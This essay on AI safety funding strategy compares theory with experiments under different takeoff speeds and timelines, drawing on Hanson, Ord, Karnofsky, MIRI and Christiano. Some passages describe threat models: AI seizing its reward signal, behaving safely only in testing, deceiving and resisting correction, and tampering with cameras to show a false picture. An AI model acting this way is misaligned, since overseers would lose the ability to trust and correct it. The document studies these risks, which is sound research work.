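The columns of the table refer to effective work, which may grow much more slowly than spending. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that solving problems depends mostly on total resources rather than time. In the discussion of *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to one of his posts, he said that people who expect warning, more money and better tools should be tempted to save their resources for later.

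Others in that discussion compared alignment to inventing general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times as fast. One participant guessed from experience with software that output is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers, so going from 10 programmers to 1,000 only triples the output. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, a funder who accepts this guess should use the first column of the table and prefer work for a *gradual* takeoff by three to one. Someone replied that if the solution is a single breakthrough that a small team could make, a hundred independent teams have roughly a hundred times the chance of finding it.

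MIRI's view that theory has to proceed in sequence therefore weakens the leverage argument, because it implies that researchers who join late will add less. But it also gives a separate reason to start theory early. If later researchers can't speed up the sequential part, that part will need an early start in a gradual takeoff too.

Hanson accepted part of the leverage argument, but it led him to doubt the value of early work. In a 2017 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he said the main reason for society to worry about AI risk at that time was "foom", in which one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world within hours to months. Without foom, he expected law, competition, social norms and politics to keep AI under control, much as they do with companies. On this view, someone who thinks foom is unlikely should see much less value in early work on AI risk. In a 2019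 interview with AI Impacts, he still thought it was the wrong time for a large effort.

Hanson's conclusion is consistent with this calculation. If the chance of a fast takeoff falls from 10% to 1%, the value of an extra unit of work on that scenario falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. That is still as good as work for a gradual takeoff, but both may be worth less than a grant outside AI safety. The leverage argument only compares kinds of safety work, so a funder needs other reasons to prefer safety work to malaria nets.

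*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* disputes the claim that foom is the main reason for urgency. Property rights may not protect humans from far more capable AIs, even if many competing groups own those AIs. Aligned AIs may also cost more to build and run, in which case they might never catch up with unaligned ones that companies deployed first. These are reasons to think a gradual takeoff would be dangerous, but they make early work more valuable only if people who come later won't deal with the problem.

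### Decisions that change the odds

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that technical researchers can reasonably assume a fast takeoff when choosing a problem, because early work matters most in that case. But they called it a mistake to assume one when choosing a strategy, because strategic decisions may affect how likely a fast takeoff is.

Someone who assumes a fast takeoff would see no value in a policy that makes one less likely, and this could be a large mistake. In the invented example, people succeed 75% of the time in a gradual takeoff and 25% in a fast one, so a policy that cut the chance of a fast takeoff from 10% to 9% would raise the overall chance of success by half a percentage point. A unit of technical work for a fast takeoff raises it by about 0.011 of a percentage point. The policy therefore does as much good as about 46 such units, nearly half of all the work that people would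 do in the fast case.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's own example was *neuromorphic* AI, which is modelled on the brain. People concerned with safety had opposed it because its workings would be hard to understand and control. That would be bad in a fast takeoff. But an AI that nobody, including itself, can understand may also find it harder to improve its own design, which makes a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that safety researchers should therefore perhaps prefer the neuromorphic approach. They also worried that researchers who kept drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI might encourage someone to build it.

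They thought the field had already accepted the advice about research, but were less sure it had given enough weight to slowing takeoff down. A funder can therefore base grants for technical work and grants for policy on different assumptions about takeoff without being inconsistent.

### What is worth doing early

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, July 2014) covers work on any risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Ord first argued that people are "nearsighted" about the future, which is a reason to wait because research on a distant threat may address the wrong danger or duplicate work others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

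Some kinds of work gain from an early start:

- *Changing course.* Finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction saves more the sooner it happens.
- *Self-improvement.* Skills, influence and better organisation keep paying off for as long as they last.
- *Growth.* An hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- *Work in long sequences.* Builders cannot start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least certain of this one, since business examples suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

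He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on the first three and leave most direct research for later. At the time, the median expert estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which left 25 years or more. He made an exception for some early research that would show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect or attract donors. Foundational theory is early, direct research, so this argument counts against it unless it also brings people into the field or depends unusually heavily on steps that must be done in order.

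In a later note, Ord added Cotton-Barratt's argument as a "major additional reason" for early direct research. Cotton-Barratt argues that we don't know when the danger will arrive, and that extra work is most valuable if it arrives early, because the workforce is growing and research has diminishing returns.

Working now and waiting can be close in value. Suppose a unit of work done once a gradual takeoff is under way is worth ten units done today. Its value is 0.9 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.0009, compared with 0.001 for a unit done today for a fast takeoff. Waiting is better if the money earns a return in the meantime or pays for recruitment. On these numbers, a funder who puts the chance of a fast takeoff below about 9% should also wait.

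Early work has leverage in a fast takeoff because little work follows it. It can also have leverage if its results draw in later researchers, which is Ord's point about growth. Being early is not enough by itself. In the forum discussion of Ord's essay, one commenter suggested that people who start sooner do a larger fraction of the total work. Another replied that they take the easy discoveries and leave harder ones to everyone else, so the effects cancel. Under the 1-divided-by-total rule, the second commenter is right, because the first unit of work and the hundredth count equally towards the total.

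### Looking for what industry will miss

In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), Shlegeris argued that people worried about catastrophe will do most of the alignment research in a fast takeoff, so they can pick a technical problem and try to solve it. In a gradual takeoff, companies will put far more people onto the alignment problems in their own products than the early researchers could. He thought the early researchers should then work out which parts of the problem those companies will neglect, and do those parts. Shlegeris described this as a collaboration across time with people who may be less cautious, which requires predicting what will be obvious to whom, and when.

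This changed how Shlegeris saw some well-known proposals. In *debate*, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In *iterated distillation and amplification*, people use existing AI systems to help them train and check the next one. Shlegeris thought companies would do simple versions of both without prompting, because anyone with a useful AI will ask it to help evaluate a new one. He now valued Christiano's work on such methods for thinking through how far they could go before they failed.

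The 10,000 units will not spread evenly, which changes the calculation. If only 50 of them go to a problem that industry overlooks, and that problem would cause disaster even if people solved everything else, an extra unit on it is worth 0.9 / 50 = 0.018, eighteen times as much as a unit of work for a fast takeoff. Early researchers could be wrong nine times out of ten about what industry will overlook and still do better than by hedging against a fast takeoff. Failures that training hides are an obvious candidate for the overlooked problem. A funder who accepts Shlegeris's argument therefore has to ask whether a company would do the proposed work anyway. For much empirical work on current products, the answer may be yes.

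One objection was that most of the later work might not be relevant. A company could make a self-driving car behave well with 1,001 separate patches, such as a small built-in preference for looking at street signs, and none of them would help with a more general system. If industry's work is like that, gradual takeoff brings much less relevant work than you would expect from the spending.

Another critic thought that trying to solve the technical problem directly would be valuable even if a gradual takeoff were certain. If takeoff lasts *N* years and the research takes *N* + 1, the research will finish too late, however large *N* is. Everyone with a supercomputer also has to accept and apply the results, and scientists took decades to accept plate tectonics. This objection is stronger against leaving the work to industry than against Shlegeris's strategy, since companies in a hurry are likely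 to neglect slow, sequential research.

### Do short timelines carry leverage too?

People make a similar claim about timelines, that if transformative AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so an extra unit of work counts for more. But a short timeline makes work scarce because the field has had few years to grow, while a fast takeoff makes it scarce because there is too little warning for many new researchers to join. If AI arrived in 2060 and took off in a week, it would follow decades of accumulated research. If it arrived in 2028 and took off over ten years, it would follow very little research, but many new researchers would still have time to join.

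Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) put numbers on the timeline claim. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, and multiplied three ratios, for which he collected estimates from researchers at his institute:

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon, relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to AI soon, relative to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
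| Total work by the time of need if AI comes later, relative to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |

The medians multiply to about 3.3, so work aimed at early AI was worth around three times as much as work aimed at later AI. That assumes today's work has no effect on how much work others do. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which each field grows in proportion to the work already done on it. The second and third ratios then drop out, and the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received. On the median estimates, this made work for later AI about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay somewhere between, and called the case for more focus on early AI weak. The ranges support his caution, since combining the lowest estimates in the table gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153.

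Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a rough note by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It acknowledges that short timelines are more neglected and probably riskier, both of which leave more room to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. But longer timelines give safety funders time to gather resources. Many of these funders come from the effective altruism movement, which has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035.

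Forethought also counts how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover, which the simpler calculations leave out. Its two contributors separately estimated that this value would be 29% and 54% higher if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a handful of people are more likely to seize power if it comes early. They also estimated a higher value for 2035 than for 2045, by which time they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence. They acknowledge that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. On these estimates, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should prefer the 2027 case only if they could cut it by roughly one and a half points there.

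Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, and that funders probably don't. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully in two years, because new organisations don't have time to form and train people. With more time, and the slower takeoff that Forethought expects to go with it, funders might even be able to pay for many human-level AI researchers that people can control. This conclusion is separate from the one about takeoff speed, because a funder could follow Forethought in aiming at 2035 and still aim at a fast takeoff then.

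In 2026, Ord gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range of three to 100 years. He suspected that people working on AI risk were neglecting projects that take five or more years to have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that took that long to have an effect would keep about 80% of its expected value. One reply argued that most people should still focus on short timelines, because near-term plans can be more specific. It added that work aimed at short timelines is usually still useful if AI arrives later, which is less true the other way around.

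Because early AI and fast takeoff are probably correlated, a funder can easily count the same leverage twice. Multiplying the factor of 11 from the takeoff calculation by Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 gives a preference of about 36 to 1 for work on a fast takeoff that comes soon. But if total work is small when AI comes soon partly because takeoff would be fast, both factors include the same shortage of later researchers. To avoid this, the funder would have to estimate total work separately for each combination of date and speed.

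## Why short timelines favour experiments on existing systems

Someone who expects transformative AI soon also has reasons to prefer experiments on existing systems that don't depend on how many other people are working on safety. A short timeline affects the choice in two ways:

- *Relevance.* If transformative AI arrives within a few years, its developers will probably have used methods much like today's, so what researchers learn from today's systems is more likely to apply to it.
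- *Deadline.* Research that takes decades will not be ready.

Relevance and speed don't always favour experiments over theory, though people usually assume they do. Theory can also be relevant to existing systems if it studies neural networks, and some experiments are slow, as the case of leaded petrol shows.

An example with invented numbers shows the two effects separately. Suppose AI methods have a half-life, the time by which there is a 50% chance that something very different has replaced them. Suppose also that a foundational theory will take between 10 and 80 years, and is equally likely to be completed during any doubling of the time within that range, such as years 10 to 20 or 20 to 40.

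| Transformative AI arrives in | Today's methods survive (5-year half-life) | Today's methods survive (20-year half-life) | Today's methods survive (100-year half-life) | Theory is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50% | 84% | 97% | 0% |
| 10 years | 25% | 71% | 93% | 0% |
| 20 years | 6% | 50% | 87% | 33% |
| 40 years | 0.4% | 25% | 76% | 67% |

If the chance that experiments on existing systems will still be relevant halves every 20 years, moving AI's arrival from 40 years away to 10 nearly triples that chance, and the theory no longer has any chance of being ready. If the chance halves every 100 years, the arrival date has little effect on it. If it halves every 5 years, even AI that arrives in ten years will probably be very different from today's.

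### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky used the relevance effect in 2016 to explain why Open Philanthropy was making AI risk a major priority. He had long thought the problem important and neglected, but doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. He wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he had put significant weight on the objection that the important approaches to AI would change so much before transformative AI arrived that technical work done in 2016 would almost certainly be irrelevant.

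He changed his mind for two reasons. He now thought there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and the objection was much weaker in that case. He had also talked to more people about open technical problems, and now believed that a substantial amount of work was worth doing regardless of when transformative AI arrived.

A funder can choose research because of a short timeline that she considers unlikely. Karnofsky did not think transformative AI was more likely than not to come within 20 years, and he found it quite plausible that it was more than a century away, but he focused on the early case because the stakes were so high. Suppose research on today's methods has a 50% chance of being relevant if transformative AI comes within 20 years and a 5% chance if it comes later. If the chance of an early arrival is 10%, the overall chance of relevance is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05,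 or 9.5%, and slightly more than half of that comes from the early case.

Karnofsky wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he held his forecast of 10% or more "with moderate robustness", meaning he was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also give at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. For comparison, he gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

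Karnofsky looked at surveys first but put little weight on them. The one he found most useful, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's, asked leading AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For a 10% chance of this, the median date was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky suspected that the researchers had answered off the cuff and had not allowed for how fast their field was growing. He also worried that people who engage with such questions are unusually enthusiastic about the technology. He thought estimates of when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power had very little bearing on what AI would be able to do.

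Karnofsky put more weight on long discussions with three friends in machine learning: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other researchers, they listed the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce and discussed what research might lead to each. Nothing on the list clearly required many major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error, and the group's combined views pointed to a chance of 10% or more. Karnofsky acknowledged that his friends were fairly junior and not a representative sample, and he did not expect to convince readers who had not heard the discussions.

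How soon transformative AI might arrive depended largely on whether AI would advance through many specialised ideas or a few general ones. Recent progress in *deep learning*, which trains neural networks with many layers, suggested that a few might be enough. In one image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Deep learning had also greatly improved speech recognition and helped a program beat one of the world's best Go players. Karnofsky thought it was a realistic possibility that further work on deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would produce transformative AI.

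The main route Karnofsky could see to an early arrival of AI went through deep learning, so if AI did arrive early, safety research on deep learning would have studied the right kind of system. This is a better reason than short timelines alone to expect experiments on existing systems to be relevant. But his route also allowed for new breakthroughs as general as deep learning, each of which could change AI about as much as deep learning had. After three of them, the results of an experiment on a 2016 system might be of little use to researchers.

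Karnofsky called 20 years an "urgent" timescale for a philanthropist. He thought philanthropy was well suited to long-term investments that were unlikely to succeed, and that it had often taken a very long time to produce results, especially when donors mainly supported the gradual growth of organisations and fields. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, AI risk would still have been an Open Philanthropy focus area, but a lower priority. He therefore saw short timelines as a reason to start slow work immediately, whereas people who cite them against theory see them as a reason not to fund slow work at all.

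His other reason, which applied regardless of when powerful AI arrived, was that researchers could already work on some of the problems. He listed making machine-learning systems easier to understand, stopping a system from taking control of its own reward, formally verifying neural networks, and developing a better theoretical understanding of what properties powerful AI should have. He thought such work might solve these problems, provide stepping stones to later solutions, or help build the community that would eventually deal with the risk. If these benefits give research a 30% rather than 5% chance of being relevant after a late arrival, the overall chance in the earlier sum rises to 32%, and the early case contributes less than a sixth of it.

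Neither reason singles out experiments. Karnofsky was arguing that people could do useful technical work in 2016, and he was willing to fund both theory and experiments. His two reasons probably shared some sources, because Open Philanthropy was consulting its closest technical contacts about both the timeline and which problems mattered most. Two of the three friends behind the forecast, Amodei and Olah, led the writing of a list of safety problems for machine-learning researchers, published in June 2016, and Karnofsky added a link to it.

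Karnofsky's view of AI risk in general had also changed for other reasons. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he writes that he had originally guessed that experts had strong reasons not to be concerned and weren't bothering to argue with people who were worried. He stopped believing this as he got to know AI researchers better. That change was about whether the danger was real, and would have been just as justified if AI were 50 years away.

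### MIRI's agenda for machine learning

In May 2016, MIRI responded to the progress in deep learning by announcing that half of its team, led by Jessica Taylor, would spend the next year or more on a new agenda (MIRI 2016). The new agenda was to study what would happen if techniques like those of 2016 succeeded in creating general AI. MIRI's existing research made no assumption about when AI would match people or whether it would resemble machine learning.

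In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the written version of a talk, Taylor listed the agenda's assumptions. They were that future AI would probably resemble a more powerful version of existing machine-learning systems in many ways, that general AI would probably arrive within a couple of decades or so, and that it was a good idea to build *task-directed* AI. Such AI carries out limited jobs, such as building a million houses, instead of trying to work out and pursue everything people value.

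Taylor was not confident that all of this was true, but thought it plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. She also said that someone could reject either forecast and still support the work. Someone who expects general AI to look very different from machine learning might support it because the machine-learning aspects of general AI are easier to study now and unlikely to become completely irrelevant. Someone who expects general AI to take a long time might still concentrate on early scenarios because they are more urgent. In slides of the same name from August 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues had claimed only that general AI might come within 20 years and might resemble existing systems.

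During its fundraiser that autumn, MIRI said the agenda assumed a relatively pessimistic scenario, in which there might be little time before general AI, and so little for alignment research, and the technology might not be much more principled than deep learning. Karnofsky had found it encouraging that advanced AI might resemble deep learning, because research done in 2016 could then be useful. MIRI found it worrying, because its researchers doubted that people could align advanced AI built with such methods.

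MIRI responded with theory rather than experiments. In its August 2016 strategy update, it said the new agenda would develop "formal models and theoretical tools" for systems similar to existing machine learning (MIRI, 2016). The agenda paper, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), required solutions to work even for systems far more capable than any that existed. A method could not rely on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

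One of its eight topics was *inductive ambiguity identification*, which means getting a system to recognise when its training examples do not determine the right answer in a new case. Taylor and colleagues illustrated it with a well-known parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to judge brightness.

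In her talk, Taylor explained an existing approach called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. The system plays a game in which it has a list of candidate rules, one of which is correct. For each new picture, it can either answer, and lose the game if it is wrong, or output "don't know" and then see the label. The aim is never to lose and to output "don't know" as rarely as possible.

Suppose the list has four rules and the labels are always reliable. The system checks which rules fit everything it has seen. If they all agree about a new picture, it gives that answer, which must be right because the correct rule is one of them. If they disagree, it requests the label, which eliminates at least one rule. For example, the rules disagree about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, because a rule based on brightness gives "American" and a rule based on shape gives "Soviet". The system therefore requests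 at most three labels and never makes a mistake. In the more general version that Taylor described, the system needs more labels because the answers are probabilities, each label is a random draw, and the system may be wrong by a small margin.

This comes close to the guarantee Taylor and colleagues wanted, that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. But it holds only if the correct rule is on the list, and no list that fits in a computer will describe the real world exactly. The method also works only for very simple families of rules. Taylor was trying to replace the requirement that the list contain the correct rule with a weaker one, that the system's starting probability for each rule be at least 1/*k* of its probability under the "true" but unknown starting point, for some fixed number *k*. Her early results were promising in some cases, but the work was incomplete.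 So the agenda gained from the relevance effect but might not be finished in time, because its theory was a long way from applying to the neural networks that had prompted it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), led by Amodei and Olah, proposed studying some of the same practical safety problems empirically in existing machine-learning systems. Taylor and colleagues considered both that work and their own valuable, and said theirs differed mainly in covering broader and less explored topics. Both groups were working on systems that resembled existing ones, so short timelines alone cannot explain why one chose experiments and the other chose proofs.

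Apart from timelines, MIRI also favoured the new agenda because machine-learning researchers could see its connection to their own work more easily than that of logical uncertainty. This made collaboration easier, and MIRI hoped it would encourage more of them to work on alignment.

### When the method stays the same and the behaviour changes

A short timeline makes it more likely that the first dangerous systems will use familiar methods, but they may still behave differently from weaker systems built with those methods. Taylor and colleagues gave the example of a system that learns to play a video game by being rewarded for its score. A weak learner has to play the game properly, while a better one might find a glitch that produces enormous scores and ignore the rest of the game. An experiment on the weak learner would not have revealed this problem, even if developers had trained both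 with the same method.

In the same post as his relevance argument, Karnofsky similarly warned that a system might not seize control of its own reward until it was quite sophisticated and had access to a lot of real-world data. It could therefore appear safe in testing and cause trouble once people relied on it. He accepted that existing systems could be relevant to future ones, but not that tests on them would reveal every danger.

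An early date also doesn't give people time to learn from failures near the dangerous level, because that depends on takeoff speed. A funder who cites short timelines as a reason for experiments therefore also has to argue that important failures will appear in weaker systems and that there will be time to act on them.

A funder can expect experiments on existing systems to be relevant even with a long timeline. One participant in a 2015 discussion of MIRI's research pointed out that neural networks had been around for a very long time and made progress whenever computers got a bit faster. If that continues, the 100-year column of the table may be closer to the truth, and experiments on neural networks could still be relevant to AI that arrives in 40 years. This history shows that a long timeline need not mean a new paradigm, but it is not conclusive, because neural networks changed a great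 deal during that time and researchers could not have learned much about modern ones from the early ones.

Experiments also give researchers better feedback than theory does, whether timelines are short or long. In a later interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky said the field had moved from frustrating conceptual work to concrete engineering problems, where people can tell whether they have succeeded.

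### Does theory help before it is finished?

Short timelines favour experiments most strongly if an unfinished theory is worth nothing. In March 2015, MIRI opened a forum for technical discussion of its agenda and ruled that recent advances in machine learning were off topic. A critic in the discussion thread *New forum for MIRI research* expected general AI in 10 to 15 years, with self-improving superintelligence soon after. The critic objected that an approach that puts theory first and ignores practicalities is "useless until it nears completion", and asked whether MIRI would have practical results in time.

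A researcher working for MIRI replied that general AI within 10 to 15 years was fairly unlikely, but that it might be worth having "half-solutions" by then just in case. The researcher did not know a good way to produce them and asked whether the critic had a plan. The critic suggested *boxing*, which uses physical limits and incentives to stop a possibly hostile AI from doing damage. People could then use the AI to solve engineering problems, above all how to make humans more intelligent.

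The two also disagreed, much as Soares and the reader of MIRI's agenda had, about whether real AI will resemble an ideal design. The researcher wanted to work out the ideal first and then see how well practical methods such as deep learning could stand in for its parts. If the critic was right that the ideal design and practical methods have nothing in common, the second stage might take longer than the first or never work, so a timeline long enough to work out the ideal design might be too short to produce a usable one.

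The researcher, like Soares, cited Turing as an example of theory coming first. The critic answered that Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer nearly a century earlier, and another participant added that Konrad Zuse, who built an early working computer, may not have known of Turing's work. These examples show that engineers can make progress without the theory, at least when failures are harmless.

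The critic's claim that unfinished theory is useless was too strong. Another participant quoted a passage by Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that needs unlimited computing power. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed agents like AIXI and showed that several kinds would take direct control of the inputs that give them their reward. Five years later, Karnofsky listed this among the problems worth working on, and Taylor and colleagues included it in their machine learning agenda. Researchers had learned of this danger from theory long before anyone had a complete theory of safe AI. People might have thought of it anyway, since scientists in the 1950s had already seen rats repeatedly press a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains.

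Another participant in the thread put the median date for general AI close to 2070. The critic thought that long before then, people would have uploaded human minds to computers or enhanced human intelligence, so they could keep pace with AI. The critic therefore did not conclude that the later date would give MIRI time to finish its theory. This forecast is speculative, but it shows that a longer timeline helps theory only if nothing else solves the problem first.

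People who favour theory can also cite MIRI's argument that slow research must start soonest, but the argument holds only for some AI arrival dates. If a theory takes 30 years to develop, starting today rather than in five years affects whether it is ready in time only if AI arrives 30 to 35 years from now. If AI arrives in 15 years, the theory will not be ready either way, and if AI arrives in 50, the theory will be ready either way.

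A funder who pays for such a theory is therefore betting on a fairly long timeline. The possibility of AI in 15 years gives her no additional reason to start now, but it is a reason to ask which parts of the theory people could use early. A clear description of a danger may be useful within a few years, while a proof that some design avoids it may take the full 30 years.

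## What follows when the two beliefs are combined

Someone who funds a theory that will take 30 years to develop is betting that advanced AI will arrive late. But whether theory or experiments are the better grant also depends on how long takeoff lasts. The small model below combines the two forecasts. Its inputs are invented, so it illustrates how the beliefs interact but does not estimate real-world outcomes.

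Suppose that theory pays off if researchers finish it before takeoff ends and it applies to the systems people build. Experiments pay off if the tools and skills that researchers develop on today's systems still work when takeoff begins, and people then use them to expose the dangerous problem before takeoff ends. The chances are:

- Theory: *a* × (1 − e^(−(*T* + *D*)/*S*))
- Experiments: e^(−*T*/*H*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*D*/*c*))

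| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Years until takeoff begins | 30 or 5 |
| *D* | Length of takeoff in years | 0.1 or 4 |
| *a* | Chance that a finished theory applies to the systems people build | 0.25 |
| *S* | Serial time of the theory in years; the chance of finishing within *S* years is 63% | 20 |
| *H* | How long today's systems stay relevant, in years; the chance that they still are falls to 37% after *H* years | 10 |
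| *p* | Chance that one round of testing exposes the problem | 0.3 |
| *c* | Length of a round of testing in years | 0.5 |

If a takeoff starts in five years and lasts four, theorists have nine years and a 36% chance of finishing. Theory is worth a quarter of that, or 0.09. The experimenters' tools have a 61% chance of still being relevant. The takeoff has room for eight rounds of testing, and the chance that all eight miss the problem is 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6%. Experiments are therefore worth 0.61 × 0.94, or 0.57.

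| Case | *T* | *D* | Theory | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late and fast | 30 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Late and gradual | 30 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Soon and fast | 5 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Soon and gradual | 5 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Experiments are worth more than theory only when takeoff is both soon and gradual. If takeoff lasts five weeks, there is no time to use the tools, and if it is 30 years away, the tools will probably be obsolete. Experiments are 12 times as valuable if takeoff is five years away rather than 30, and about 14 times as valuable if it lasts four years rather than five weeks. Both changes together make them 167 times as valuable. The value of theory varies by less than a factor of four across the whole table, mostly because of the date, since a four-year takeoff gives theorists only four more years.

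Theory is the better choice if takeoff is more than about four years away and lasts five weeks, but if takeoff lasts four years, it must be more than about 17 years away for theory to be better. A funder who is unsure can average over the four combinations of soon or late and fast or gradual. Experiments are better on average if she gives "soon and gradual" more than about a 20% chance and thinks the other three are equally likely.

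### Changing the other inputs

Two inputs unrelated to when takeoff comes or how long it lasts can reverse these results. The first change in the next table triples *H* to 30 years, meaning AI methods change more slowly. The second keeps *H* at 10 and cuts *a* to 0.1, meaning a finished theory is less likely to apply.

| Case | Theory | Experiments if *H* = 30 | Theory if *a* = 0.1 | Experiments |
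|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late and fast | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| Late and gradual | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Soon and fast | 0.056 | 0.058 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Soon and gradual | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.57 |

If AI methods change slowly, experiments are also better when takeoff is late and gradual, and theory and experiments are equally good when it is soon and fast. If theory is less likely to apply, experiments are clearly better when takeoff is soon and fast. Two funders could therefore agree on when takeoff will happen and how long it will take but still make opposite grants, because one expects AI methods to change more slowly or thinks theory is less likely to apply.

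The model leaves out several things, most seriously the experiments that researchers will run in the five years before takeoff. If each half-year round of testing in those years had a 5% chance of exposing the problem, experiments in the soon and fast case would be worth 0.27 instead of 0.04, compared with 0.06 for theory. Even a 0.3% chance per round would put experiments ahead. The case for theory when takeoff is soon and fast therefore depends on weaker systems revealing almost nothing about the problem.

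The model also treats exposing a problem as equivalent to solving it, gives an unfinished theory no value, and leaves out the help that theory and experiments give each other. Its numbers describe whole research programmes, but a funder adds to what others are already doing, so extra money could still achieve more in the programme with the lower number.

### Why Christiano founded a theory group

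Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, and in 2021 he left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that began with theoretical research. Given his forecast, theoretical research looks like the wrong thing to fund, at least if AI is near.

In *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, Christiano, who is known for expecting a gradual takeoff, still put the chance of a fast takeoff by his own economic test at perhaps 25%. His timeline was fairly long. In an interview that year with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he gave a 5–10% chance that within ten years AI would let people do most things much faster, 25% within 20 years and 50% within 40. He expected one to five years to pass between AI that doubled human productivity and AI that made human work obsolete.

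His main reasons for theory had little to do with any of these numbers. In *My research methodology* (2021), he says he wants to rule out egregious misalignment, meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most ways of avoiding it depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He wanted a training method that would work however those facts turned out, so he looked for methods where nobody could tell a plausible story of how they would lead to disaster. Such a method would have a good chance of working even if nobody could predict what AI would look like or how quickly it would advance.

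He worked by proposing a method, inventing a story in which it fails, and using the story to design the next one:

- An AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after each action, and people rate the predicted videos. In the failure story, the AI finds a plan that gains influence in ways people can't recognise, then uses that influence to tamper with the cameras and show people a pleasing fiction.
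- To prevent this, people use AI assistants to help them judge plans. But the AI may have learned to predict things the cameras never show, such as what code a computer is running, by a process too complex to divide into pieces that assistants can check.
- The next method searches only for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano's failure story had an AI that simulated everything from atoms upwards. He then noticed that the story was impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. A looser version, with a model that is merely alien to people, survived, so he went back to improving the method.

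Christiano's theoretical work did not require a system to test. He thought it was often easier to invent one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, so he could go through many rounds of theory quickly. For him, theory was a form of trial and error that he could do before takeoff. Its weakness is that a failure story can show only that a method *might* fail. If nobody can think of one, that is evidence of safety only to the extent that people are good at thinking of them. Christiano did not expect a proof of safety, and he believed experiments could still reveal failures that nobody had foreseen.

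He put the chance of finding a method that seemed to work at 25–50%. The people around him were more doubtful; he said they thought it probably wouldn't happen but were excited for him to try. He also gave a roughly 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered. He therefore wanted both kinds of research to continue in parallel, and expected spending on applied work to eventually exceed spending on theory by orders of magnitude, even if theory succeeded.

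Unlike agent foundations, ARC's first projects were meant to produce algorithms that AI companies could adopt straight away, and Christiano hoped for large improvements within a few years. In the model, that means a much shorter serial time *S* and a higher chance *a* of applying. With *S* at 5 years and *a* at 0.375, the middle of his range, theory is worth 0.31 and experiments 0.57 in the soon and gradual case. In the soon and fast case, theory is worth 0.24 and experiments 0.04. In the late and gradual case, with *H* at 30 because he expected future AI to resemble existing machine learning, theory is worth 0.37 and experiments 0.35. These values favor theory, since a method that looks right on paper may not work, but they resolve most of the puzzle. Someone with his beliefs could reasonably fund either, and more people were already working on experiments.

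### Theory during a gradual takeoff

Christiano gave a more direct argument when he returned to lead ARC in 2026, after a period advising governments and AI developers. He guessed there was a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. If so, careful use of those methods would give people months or years, probably not decades, to find other methods. He expected that period to be chaotic, with urgent threats taking up most of the attention of a few people and AI still poor at strategic and conceptual work. So he thought researchers should do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand.

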